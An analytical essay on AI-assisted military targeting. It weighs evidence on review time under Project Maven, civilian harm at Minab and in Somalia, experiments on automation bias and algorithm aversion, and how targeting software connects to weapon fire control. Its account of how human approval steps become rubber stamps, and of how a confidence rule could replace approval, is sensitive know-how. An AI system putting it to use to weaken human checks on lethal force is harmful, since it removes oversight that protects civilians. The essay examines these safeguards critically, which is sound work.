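The objection is weaker for the targets that software finds. According to Albergotti, the US military uses AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, while buildings listed long ago depend on older, human-led work. A launcher that a drone spotted ten minutes ago has no decades-old file, so its whole review takes place between detection and strike, where the short times in the table apply. The early checks therefore give the most protection to buildings listed long ago, where AI contributes least. The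 platform-wide totals from Iran mix the two kinds of target.

A second objection is that software shortens data gathering rather than analysis. Drew Cukor, who ran Project Maven's day-to-day work, said in an interview that gathering data used to take 97 per cent of the time, which left 3 per cent for analysis. If an analyst spent an hour on each target, just under two minutes of it went on analysis. If software did all the gathering, the analyst could spend the full hour analysing one target, more than 30 times as long as before, or could still spend just under two minutes on each and get through 33 targets an hour. Cukor's percentages are compatible with either outcome.

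The Scarlet Dragon comparison gives a hint of which one happened. If 97 per cent of the work of 2,000 staff was collecting data, then analysis was the work of about 60 people. A cell of 20 that matches their output has about a third of the analysis time per target, even if collecting data now takes no staff time. This is a rough estimate, because Cukor's 3 per cent for analysis was an offhand figure about a different group of people, and the small cell may have relied on analysts elsewhere whom the comparison leaves out. But savings in data collection alone can't explain a hundredfold cut in staff, because removing 97 per cent of the work would cut staff by a factor of 33 at most.

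Maven may also have removed a layer of checking. Manson told Hendrix that much of Cukor's effort went into bypassing the military's separate intelligence branch and delivering AI straight to the people who run operations. Cukor wanted them to have better intelligence, and the old separation was slow, but it meant that someone other than the person planning the strike had looked at the evidence first.

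### The school in Minab

In February 2026, at the start of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) reports at least 175 dead, most of them children, while Iranian state media have reported at least 168 children killed. Pentagon investigators preliminarily concluded, as the New York Times first reported, that American forces had hit the school by mistake while attacking an adjacent base. The school building had once been part of that base.

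More than 120 House Democrats asked the defence secretary whether AI, and Maven in particular, had picked out the school, and whether a person had verified it. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that Pete Hegseth has spoken publicly in general terms, telling a Senate committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." Lyngaas adds that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limit on where in the process they may use AI. Hegseth's statement does not specify how long people had to decide or what information they had.

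Albergotti's sources blame people rather than software. They say the compound in Minab would have been a deliberate target, listed well before the war, and that analysts missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images. Analysts also either missed public information that a school stood there, including Iranian business listings, or failed to add it to the targeting database, according to the sources. The sources think AI would probably have avoided the error because it can compare more images and documents than a person can, but nobody has shown that anyone ran such software on this target. Several of the people quoted are former officials describing how reviews normally work, not what happened in this one.

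If the sources are right, Minab illustrates the weakness of early vetting better than it illustrates someone approving an AI recommendation in seconds. A file that staff checked years ago can be wrong by the day of the strike, and the 24 to 48 hours beforehand are then the only chance to notice. Reviewers had a great many files to reopen at once before a campaign that struck more than 1,000 targets in a day. It is unclear whether that workload contributed, because the Pentagon has not published how many people did the last check or how many minutes they spent on Minab.

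The strike still shaped the debate. On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing entitled *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told the commission human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions that AI shapes. They argued that a person can approve a strike without the time or information to challenge it, and criticised cuts to the staff who work on protecting civilians. Their argument is a sound description of how approval can fail, but it doesn't establish how often it has failed.

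### Somalia before and after Maven

Only one published study, Shabibi's *Maven's dawn*, compares civilian harm before and after the military introduced AI into targeting in a particular campaign. Airwars, a British organisation that records civilian casualties, published it in November 2026, and The Intercept carried a version titled *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026).

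The study uses Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007, which are compiled from local reports and official statements. According to Manson's book, Maven's image-recognition software arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by American special forces. Namir Shabibi compared the two years before that date with the two years after. The figures below are the article's, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), except for deaths per strike, which are calculated from them.

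| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths comes from the rise in strikes. If the average number of civilians killed per strike had not changed, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60, which is 35 more than before. The other 19 or so of the 54 additional deaths come from the higher average number killed per strike.

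That second part is the one that would reveal worse targeting, but it is statistically weak. One strike in seven is about 9 out of 64, and one in five is about 31 out of 153. If the underlying risk hadn't changed, chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. The increase in strikes is far too large to be chance, but it has another obvious explanation.

In 2017 the Trump administration designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". This relaxed the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, writes that, in the same change, the Pentagon lowered the threshold for strikes, moved approval away from the White House and let more junior commanders authorise them. He counts 144 strikes in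 the first year of Trump's second term, more than half the total for Trump's whole first term, which was itself a record. Maven had been in service for years by then, so the number of strikes seems to follow the president's policy at least as closely as it follows the software.

The change in the rules also affects review time, since a commander who must be nearly certain has to look for longer. More permissive rules and faster software both shorten review, and they arrived in Somalia within the same year. The rules changed first, so some of the strikes counted as "before" Maven already took place under the looser standard. Comparing only the months between the two changes with the following two years would separate their effects better, but the sample would be even smaller. Shabibi also names the growing use of private contractors as a factor.

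According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, much of the information in the records from before 2019 came from another organisation, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. Airwars took over in spring 2019, during the "after" period, so closer monitoring could have turned up more harm. A nine-month review of the whole record reduced this risk, and Airwars (2020) reported that the review found much more alleged civilian harm than earlier counts. The study also appears to include weaker allegations. It counts at least 104 deaths across its two periods, while Airwars' low estimate for declared or likely American actions since 2007 is 91.

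US Africa Command's official count of civilian casualties is too low to show a trend or to be a useful check on Airwars. The command had acknowledged only two casualties in more than a decade of operations, a woman and a child killed in April 2018, according to The Intercept (2020). Its internal documents, however, listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 alone, alleging that American and allied attacks had killed or wounded at least 18 civilians.

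Shabibi doesn't claim that Maven caused the deaths. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and he writes that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across enough cases. He concludes more firmly that nothing in the record supports the claim that AI reduced harm in Somalia. That is a fair reading of the numbers, but the same lack of disclosure would hide an improvement. The totals could be the same if Maven had made each strike somewhat safer while looser rules made strikes much more dangerous. Asked about the findings, Palantir said that Maven's "superior technology" was critical to protecting civilians in war, but gave no figures.

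Early Maven was also a different tool from the one in the Scarlet Dragon exercises. It mainly detected objects in drone video. Manson's book reports that the first models were less than 30 per cent accurate in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10 per cent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, since the developers first trained the software on thousands of hours of Somali footage. Where they do apply, a reviewer with 72 seconds per detection spends most of the time rejecting false alarms and has little left for the detections that matter.

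Shabibi does describe one attack that can be traced from the software's detection to the strike. During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who later told the American broadcaster NPR that the three were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The software had worked as its makers intended, but the commander had to decide during the raid who was in the vehicle, and Shabibi doesn't say how long he had.

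## Whether people overrule the machine's recommendation

Not every reviewer who has time to reject a wrong target does so. The critics' second premise is that people who are short of time approve what the machine recommends. Experiments testing this on soldiers are newer and fewer than those from civilian work, and their results are mixed.

### Too much trust and too little

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, distinguishes two kinds of mistake that automation bias leads to: errors of commission and errors of omission. A person makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, for example by confirming the software's "missile launcher" label on a farm truck. A person makes an error of omission by failing to act because the machine raised no alert. For example, an analyst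 might not look for an ambulance parked beside a real launcher because the software didn't flag one.

An approval step mainly guards against errors of commission. It shows the reviewer a target to accept or reject, but nothing prompts them to ask what the screen has left out. War on the Rocks (2026), a defence website, published an argument that this problem is separate from automation bias. In classic automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the recommended one. If the software never shows the alternatives, the commander cannot compare them with the recommendation.

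Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject automated advice that is better than one's own judgement. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014) used the term for people who choose human forecasters over superior algorithms. Logg and colleagues (2019), quoted in Collins's *Algorithm aversion*, however, found that lay people often preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's. Experienced professionals relied on it less, and were less accurate as a result.

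Aversion to the software's recommendations can lead to deaths as well as less accurate decisions. If the software correctly labels a vehicle as civilian and the crew doesn't believe it, the crew may attack.

### An aircraft-identification test in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had to decide from an aircraft's features whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had either 10 or 7 seconds to answer and the researchers hid some of the aircraft's features partly or completely.

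After each answer, most participants received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The researchers described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice, and more often when the adviser was described as well tested. The likelihood of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 per cent for those in the middle, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with a little knowledge to overestimate it.

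This measure counts switches to good and bad advice alike, so the curve shows who relied on the AI but not who made mistakes because of it. The pattern is also weak, since the regressions explain 2 per cent or less of the variation in switching. Horowitz and Kahn tested the general public because they saw no reason to expect military staff to do this task differently, an assumption they tested in their next study.

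### The West Point experiment

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test in May 2025 to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who will become Army officers (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They emailed 529 students on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the test for a tiny course bonus. The comparison group was the 702 people in the nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

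This time they separated good AI advice from bad in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by comparing the aircraft with a guide.

| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following wrong advice when given it | 8.3% | 18.2% |

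The last row is higher than the second because it covers only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, about half of all rounds. It also adjusts for age, sex, trust in AI, AI background and skill at the task. After adjustment, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 60 per cent lower than the public's.

The cadets were therefore much harder to mislead, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove military training was the cause. All of the cadets had received it, so there was no untrained group of cadets to compare them with. They also differed from the public sample in that they were all at an American academy, more of them studied technical subjects, and they took the test three years later, after chatbots had become common. An experiment that trained some cadets and not others would give a better answer.

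Skill may matter more than the adjustment suggests. In practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent. There were only two possible answers, so the public did barely better than chance and had good reason to take advice.

The finding about algorithm aversion is less reliable than it looks. The researchers conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. About 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds should have had correct advice. If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as in practice, they would have disagreed with that advice in only about 60 of those rounds, yet the researchers counted 229 rejections. That count therefore seems to include many rounds in which the cadet was already right and the AI agreed, so there was nothing to change.

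Cadets who started with the correct answer switched to the AI's wrong one about 10 per cent of the time, compared with about 35 per cent for members of the public. These figures come from the same rough method and strengthen the finding about automation bias.

The cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it wasn't, while the public switched at almost the same rate in both cases. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to the cadets. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-judged trust, but the "well-tested" advisers were wrong as often as the others, so the cadets were relying on a label that had no bearing on accuracy in this experiment. Officers in a real unit would also have to take someone else's word for how well the software had been tested.

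The newer study adds a military sample and a direct count of mistakes, but it doesn't confirm the earlier curve. Once the researchers controlled for the other differences, knowledge and experience of AI didn't predict who followed wrong advice. But they tested only for a straight-line relationship, so they could have missed a rise followed by a fall.

Both experiments probably understate how much people would rely on good software. The advice was wrong half the time, and an armed force would be unlikely to keep a targeting system that performed so badly. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A cadet who resists a wrong label in a twelve-minute survey might accept one after a month of correct labels. The study also couldn't measure errors of omission,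 because participants could make corrections only when they received advice.

### Soldiers who distrust the software

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), the legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information closed the gap. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, the deference to software that critics expect. Shereshevsky (2026) also describes the study in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*.

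This is the largest of the military experiments and the closest to a real targeting screen. But aversion here means only that people approved the software's recommendations less often than those of human officers. Reviewers who approved 70 per cent of the wrong targets proposed by officers and 60 per cent of those proposed by software would count as averse to the software, but would still let most of its errors through.

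The participants were also not at war, and no commander was demanding more targets. Shereshevsky warns against reading too much into a single study. Its result is compatible with the account of the officer who said he spent 20 seconds on each Lavender target, because an army can set a pace that its officers would not choose. In the West Point study, Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if standing orders tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting mistakes come from the orders, not from any individual's bias.

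Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, showed 81 Australian officer cadets video clips of an unknown person near friendly troops and asked them to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. In some clips, labels like those of image-recognition software named objects on the screen, such as the rifle or camera the person was holding, and some of these labels were wrong. Neither the correct nor the incorrect labels detectably changed the cadets' decisions, so the study found no sign of deference or distrust, although an experiment this small could easily miss a modest effect.

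American researchers saw people defer to a machine in a similar task. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants had to tell enemy combatants from civilians in ambiguous images. They reversed their identifications when a robot adviser disagreed, though its disagreement was random.

The most likely explanation for the difference is how well people could check the machine's recommendation themselves. The Australian cadets watched a person for up to 20 seconds and could see what he or she was holding. Holbrook's participants were uncertain, so the robot's assessment influenced them more. Horowitz and Kahn's results also fit this explanation, since people changed their answers 3.4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds.

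If that explanation is right, an analyst will overrule software more readily about a truck in clear drone footage than about a person it has marked as a militant based on phone records. No picture can settle whether someone belongs to an armed group. None of these experiments tested that kind of judgement, although critics worry about it most.

### Time pressure, stakes and fatigue

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether both photographs showed the same person. Participants answered once, saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system, and answered again. The researchers told them truthfully that the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time.

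Participants changed their answers in 17.7 per cent of the two-second rounds, 17.0 per cent of the five-second rounds and 14.8 per cent of the ten-second rounds. Time pressure increased reliance by only about three percentage points, and part of that increase was sensible, because people with two seconds made more mistakes to begin with.

There is weaker evidence that time pressure made people accept more of the system's errors. The system's wrong verdicts cut participants' accuracy by 44 per cent in the two-second rounds, 45 per cent in the five-second rounds and 31 per cent in the ten-second rounds. The smaller drop in the ten-second rounds could be due to chance, because each participant saw only two wrong verdicts at each speed.

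Help from the system raised participants' accuracy from 65.3 to 78.9 per cent, still well below the 92.3 per cent that the system achieved by itself. Participants would have done better by approving every verdict without looking. This would be a reasonable argument for removing the human where the software is reliably better and the decision depends only on the identification it makes. But a reviewer approving a strike must also judge whether the attack is lawful, and may be the only check if the software fails in unfamiliar conditions.

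Time pressure has a similar effect on doctors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study with 28 participants, measured reliance on AI advice on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely). The average rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it. More experienced participants relied on the advice less.

More time may not help people catch bad recommendations if they spend it on the wrong thing. In the experiment in *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake deliberated for longer but followed wrong AI advice more often, though this result is only a trend. It goes against the common assumption, which Shereshevsky shares, that high stakes make people reluctant to rely on machines.

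Fatigue can make reviewers overconfident without making them rely more on the machine. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, participants used software that pointed out possible undersea threats. Tired participants used it about as much as alert ones but were more confident in their false alarms. A tired targeting officer who feels sure of a target may therefore be a poor judge of whether it needs a second look.

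### Patriot and Aegis

Air defence has the best-documented wartime cases of people approving a machine's mistake. The US Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot both track incoming missiles and aircraft and can fire without human approval. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, a person must order each engagement.

In the Georgetown study, Kahn and colleagues describe three friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In one, allied forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system. In the other two, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. According to Breaking Defense, Patriot made only 11 launches, so nearly one in five hit a friendly aircraft. The Army had already introduced safety measures meant to put humans firmly in control when one of its crews shot down the F-18.

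Patriot's task was difficult partly because real threats were so rare. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites the Defense Science Board's count of nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days. Mistaking only one sortie in 5,000 for a missile would have produced about eight false alarms, nearly as many as the real attacks. A crew that had learned from exercises to expect missiles would have been wrong almost half the time it trusted an alarm.

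Patriot crews had also learned to trust the system, partly because of its success in the 1991 Gulf War. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, since operators have very little time against a ballistic missile. Critics of the training said it emphasised "rote drills" over judgement. In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was only in semi-automatic mode, and a person approved firing on a wrongly identified radar contact. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew becomes "a de facto fully automated system".

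The Navy trained its Aegis crews to rely on people. Several qualified sailors helped identify each radar contact, and they could do it by hand even when the system was in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned that the equipment that electronically checks whether an aircraft is friendly might be faulty, and told crews to have other aircraft look at the contact if possible. But if time was short and no answer came, they were to assume the contact was an enemy, so more human involvement didn't always mean more caution.

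In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and an Iraqi jet had struck another American warship the year before.

In the West Point study, Kahn and colleagues say the crew rejected the system's output, which would make this a case of algorithm aversion. The Georgetown study suggests instead that the crew failed to take in what the system showed. Better training in when to trust a system might help a crew that distrusts it, but not one too stressed to read it.

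Training and doctrine are not the only explanations for these accidents. In *Machine Failing* (2024), the international relations scholar Jeffrey Ding examines the Vincennes and 2003 Patriot cases and traces military accidents like these to how armed forces buy and develop software. In an earlier Patriot failure, the system lost precision when crews ran it for a long time without restarting it. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect anyone to use the system that way.

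The contrast shows that people can approve a machine's wrong identification in a real war. It doesn't prove that one training philosophy is safer, because it compares two very different systems on the basis of a few accidents.

### How many errors get through

The harm caused by deference depends on how many of the software's errors reviewers catch. In a hypothetical case, software recommends 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong, and reviewers approve all 900 correct ones.

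| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Wrong targets rejected | Wrong targets approved | Wrong targets as a share of all approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 5.3% |
| 10% | 10 | 90 | 9.1% |

If reviewers catch only 10 per cent of the software's wrong targets, the list they approve is almost as bad as the software's own. Catching 80 per cent makes the list far better, and nobody could fairly call those reviewers a rubber stamp. Even then, 2.2 per cent of approved targets would be wrong, or six or seven a day at the later pace of the Iran war, about 300 strikes a day.

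More accurate software doesn't necessarily reduce the number of wrong targets that reviewers approve. If a new version halves the error rate to 5 per cent, there are 50 wrong targets among the 1,000. If reviewers then stop checking carefully because the software is nearly always right, and catch only 10 per cent of the errors, they approve 45 wrong targets. That is more than twice as many as careful reviewers approved with the worse software.

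Aversion could give commanders a different reason to weaken review. Suppose reviewers catch 80 of the 100 errors in the original case but also reject 20 per cent of the 900 correct targets. Of their 260 rejections, 180 are mistakes. A commander who looks only at those totals could conclude that review mostly blocks correct strikes, although it also prevented 80 wrong ones.

No armed force publishes how often its targeting staff reject the software's recommendations, so outsiders can't tell which row is closest to practice. Even a published rejection rate wouldn't be enough, because a staff that rejects 2 per cent could be checking excellent software carefully or bad software carelessly. An armed force could tell which by planting known false targets in exercises and counting how many its staff approve.

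Laboratory experiments can show that people defer to a machine more when they are rushed or can't check its recommendation themselves. They can't measure how often operators overrule recommendations in war, because participants don't work twelve-hour shifts for a superior who wants more targets, and they know that nobody will die if they are wrong.

### Training and interface remedies

Training is the remedy with the most official support. Nearly 60 states have endorsed a political declaration on military AI that calls for training to reduce automation bias. The Georgetown study recommends qualification standards that require users to show they understand what a system can and can't do. It also recommends that organisations review their policies whenever the technology changes.

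There is still little evidence that training works. West Point cadets made fewer errors than the public, which is encouraging, but training is only one possible reason. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a middling knowledge of AI relied on it more than those with almost none, which suggests that a little training could do harm. They didn't train anyone, though, so their finding is only a reason to test short courses before relying on them.

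Another remedy is to add "cognitive forcing functions", features that make people think before they accept advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites work by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that these features can reduce overreliance. One simple version is to ask reviewers for their own judgement before they see the machine's. The nine-country, West Point and face-matching experiments all did this, so they already included a safeguard that real systems may lack. In the Maven Smart System, the software's yellow box is on the screen when the analyst starts looking. Asking for a judgement first is slower, though, because an analyst who has to search an image unaided will take longer than one who confirms a label.

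Designers can also have the software explain its recommendations. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that explanations prevent blind acceptance only if they make checking the advice easier, or more worthwhile, than trusting it. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent, but not when they were given information about its confidence. A reviewer may therefore gain more from seeing the three images behind a "launcher" label than from a note that the software is 94 per cent sure.

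A better explanation can also persuade people to accept a recommendation whether or not it is right. In the Israeli experiments, more detail removed participants' reluctance to approve strikes that software had recommended. That is an improvement if the recommendations were good, but the same detail could also lead people to approve a strike on a wrong target. Designers should judge an explanation by whether people reject wrong recommendations more often, rather than by how much they trust the software.

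Armed forces may have to choose these features before they buy a system. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that officials certify the relevant design choices before awarding a contract. Training can continue after that, but it can't give reviewers information that is missing from the interface.

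## The link between recommendations and weapon fire control

After someone approves a wrong target, other people and machines still have to act before a weapon hits it, and each step is another chance to stop the attack. The critics' third premise is that recommendations already reach the weapon, so removing the approval step would be a small technical change. This premise combines a claim about how the systems connect with a claim about what the approval step does, and the evidence for the first claim is much better.

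### From detection to release

Suppose the missile launcher at the edge of a field is now a target for artillery. There are seven steps between the drone's camera and the shot. The table combines accounts of several American systems, and the details vary by unit.

| Step | What the software does | Where a person acts |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Labels an object in the video as a launcher | An analyst confirms or rejects the label |
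| Track | Updates the launcher's position as new data arrive | Often nobody, unless the sensors lose it |
| Approved target | Records the decision | Someone with the authority approves the attack |
| Chosen weapon | Ranks the weapons that could hit it | A user picks one |
| Digital message | Carries the target's position to the firing unit | An officer sends it, or the software does so after approval |
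| Fire-control computer | Turns the position into aiming data | Specialists may check the result |
| Release | Passes on the command to fire | A crew or pilot fires |

In the Maven Smart System the user orders the strike after choosing the weapon, so approval and weapon choice can swap places.

American artillery units have connected most of these steps. The Kentucky National Guard says its 138th Field Artillery Brigade used Maven to pass data to a fire control unit in Jordan. Staff validate what the AI has extracted, and the information can then go to AFATDS, the Army's established artillery software, which generates a fire mission (the order and data that a gun or launcher needs). According to the U.S. Army, a newer program called the Artillery Execution Suite first sent a fire mission to a launcher in May 2025. Soldiers sent the mission from the Army's targeting software through AFATDS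 and the new program to a HIMARS rocket launcher, which completed a dry fire, launching nothing. Until then, only AFATDS could send a real fire mission to guns and launchers.

The link can also connect one service's targeting data to another service's weapons. Breaking Defense's *Army and Marine Corps successfully shared fire mission data at recent exercise* (2026) describes how, in February 2026, an Army howitzer fired live at a target that the Marine Corps had supplied from its own data.

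People still act along the path from sensor to gun. The U.S. Army's *Two divisions team up to transform the Army* describes an exercise in which target data travelled that path digitally, but a fire direction centre, the team that works out how to aim, was still in the chain. *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (Bailey and Walker, 2026) reports that a fire support officer sent the mission to the guns at the Ivy Mass exercise in Colorado in May 2026. Before the exercise, a fire control officer from the same division spoke of testing an "autonomous sensor-to-shooter offensive digital kill chain", according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army 4th Infantry Division tests next-generation command systems*. "Autonomous" there probably means that data moves between systems without anyone retyping it, since an officer still decided to send the mission.

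Faster links can also make human approval look slow, because it takes up a larger share of the remaining delay. In a 2020 exercise, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in satellite images, and the system passed the data to a Marine missile unit that struck it. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that this transfer took 743 minutes in 2020 and later took less than one. A 72-second review would have been about 0.2 per cent of the combined transfer and review time in 2020, but more than half with a one-minute transfer. Other steps also take time, so the real share is lower.

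### Palantir's account of an automated strike

In May 2026, Palantir, which makes Maven, told the defence publisher Janes that customers can automate its platform to the point where a person approves a target and the software connects the sensor to the weapon (Rozouvan, *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*). In trials, a soldier on the ground approved the target and passed on the data from a phone or tablet.

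A company representative gave an example in which the platform sends a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer over Link 16, the tactical data link that NATO forces use. The pilot then only has to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. In this arrangement, only the approver and the pilot have to act.

Polly Scully, Palantir's UK defence lead, told Janes that a human remains in the loop but that the system is "adaptable to the requirement of the military". The customer therefore decides how much to automate, within the law. Palantir representatives also indicated that some European armed forces are further ahead than others in connecting sensors to weapons automatically.

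This account comes from Palantir, which has a commercial reason to present its software as both capable and under human control. The demonstration it gave Janes in London supports the claim that the connection exists more strongly than the claim that any air force relies on it in combat.

Still, the aircraft example is plausible because part of it predates Palantir's version. Shephard Media's *What is MOJO?*, a sponsored video page, describes a radio that lets ground controllers send the point they want hit directly to an attack aircraft's mission computer over Link 16. Those controllers are typically close enough to follow the fight on the ground, whereas in Palantir's version the target can come from a recommendation that the approver has seen only on a screen.

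A weaker source, *TM-40B* (2026), describes Maven more cautiously. This unofficial draft manual carries the name of US Army Europe and Africa (USAREUR-AF) but appears on an outside website. It tells soldiers that Maven "does not execute fires" and that AFATDS remains the authority for processing missions. Even if the draft is genuine, it doesn't contradict Palantir's description of what customers can set up, because it describes how one command wants its soldiers to work. Data from Maven can also lead to a shot without Maven firing anything, if AFATDS turns it into a fire mission.

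Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said in March 2026 that people always make the final decision on whether to engage, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. In the Link 16 example, the pilot makes the final decision. A pilot who can't see the target has less information than the approver, and may assume that the approver has already checked it. Cooper's statement would be true of this strike even if neither the pilot nor the approver had examined the evidence.

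### Lumberjack and the Joint Fires Network

Lumberjack is a one-way attack drone from the American company Northrop Grumman that can also drop small munitions. The US Army's 101st Airborne Division tested it in a 2026 exercise called Operation Lethal Eagle. DefenseScoop's *Army tests autonomous strike drone featuring AI-enabled targeting capabilities* (2026) reports that the Army connected the drone to Maven and used a Palantir AI agent to identify targets automatically, analyse battlefield data and suggest actions to personnel. The drone then carried out simulated strikes by dropping stand-ins for a six-pound weapon.

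Northrop Grumman's press release, carried by ASDNews (2026), lists "Full Autonomous Mission Control" among the results, but the only explanation given is that Army personnel tested the drone's capabilities through Maven. DefenseScoop adds that soldiers ran the mission from a crewed ground station, but not who approved the simulated strikes or whether anyone had to. Automatic target detection alone doesn't make the drone autonomous under Directive 3000.09, so its classification is unclear without those details.

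Barone (2025), in *Defence innovation*, writes that the Lumberjack drone flies autonomously while a "human-on-the-loop" keeps control through radio links, within and beyond line of sight. "Human-on-the-loop" implies supervision, but not that the drone must wait for permission.

The Joint Fires Network connects weapons on a much larger scale. It began in 2019 as an attempt to match targets to the best available missile, aircraft or submarine across a theatre of war, with China as the main concern. Thomas Browning, the Pentagon official then in charge, described the problem as deciding "who should shoot who" (Breaking Defense, *Who should shoot who?*, 2024). An Air Force office took over the network as a formal acquisition programme in October 2025, a week after Breaking Defense's *Joint Fires Network will complete transition from R&D to acquisition program* (2025) reported the planned transfer.

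Several descriptions of the Joint Fires Network place it close to fire control. Pentagon budget documents quoted in DefenseScoop's *Indo-Pacific Command to test prototype of Joint Fires Network this year* (2024) refer to sensors that "can provide targeting guidance to key weapons systems". AFCEA's *Initial Joint Fires Network To Be Ready Next Month* reports an early plan for the finished network to include "automation of fire control functions". In *C3BM takes lead on Joint Fires Network*, Colonel Alex Constantine, who manages the programme, says it "touches multiple parts of planning, fires control, and execution".

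These accounts give little detail on who approves an engagement. HigherGov's *Joint Fires Network (JFN)*, a summary of the 2026 budget text, states that the network helps "senior decision makers" allocate weapons and that it operates under special-access secrecy, which limits what outsiders can learn. Browning thought the answer was probably neither one headquarters pressing "Fire!" 5,000 times nor every unit chasing the same target. This suggests that he expected commanders to share out the decisions, but he was describing a planning problem, not setting a rule about approval. The public descriptions don't make clear whether "automation of fire control functions" means calculating aiming data automatically, which artillery computers already do, or firing without an order.

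### What removing approval requires

Critics are right that moving from targeting support to autonomous engagement can take only a small change in code. If the software already sends a target to a weapon once a person approves it, a programmer could replace that approval with a rule such as "treat any launcher above 95 per cent confidence as approved". That rule alone would not make the strikes as accurate and controllable as ones a person has reviewed.

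| Requirement | What integration has supplied |
|---|---|
| Software permission to proceed | Most of it, where the weapon has no crew |
| Target recognition that is reliable without a check | Not shown |
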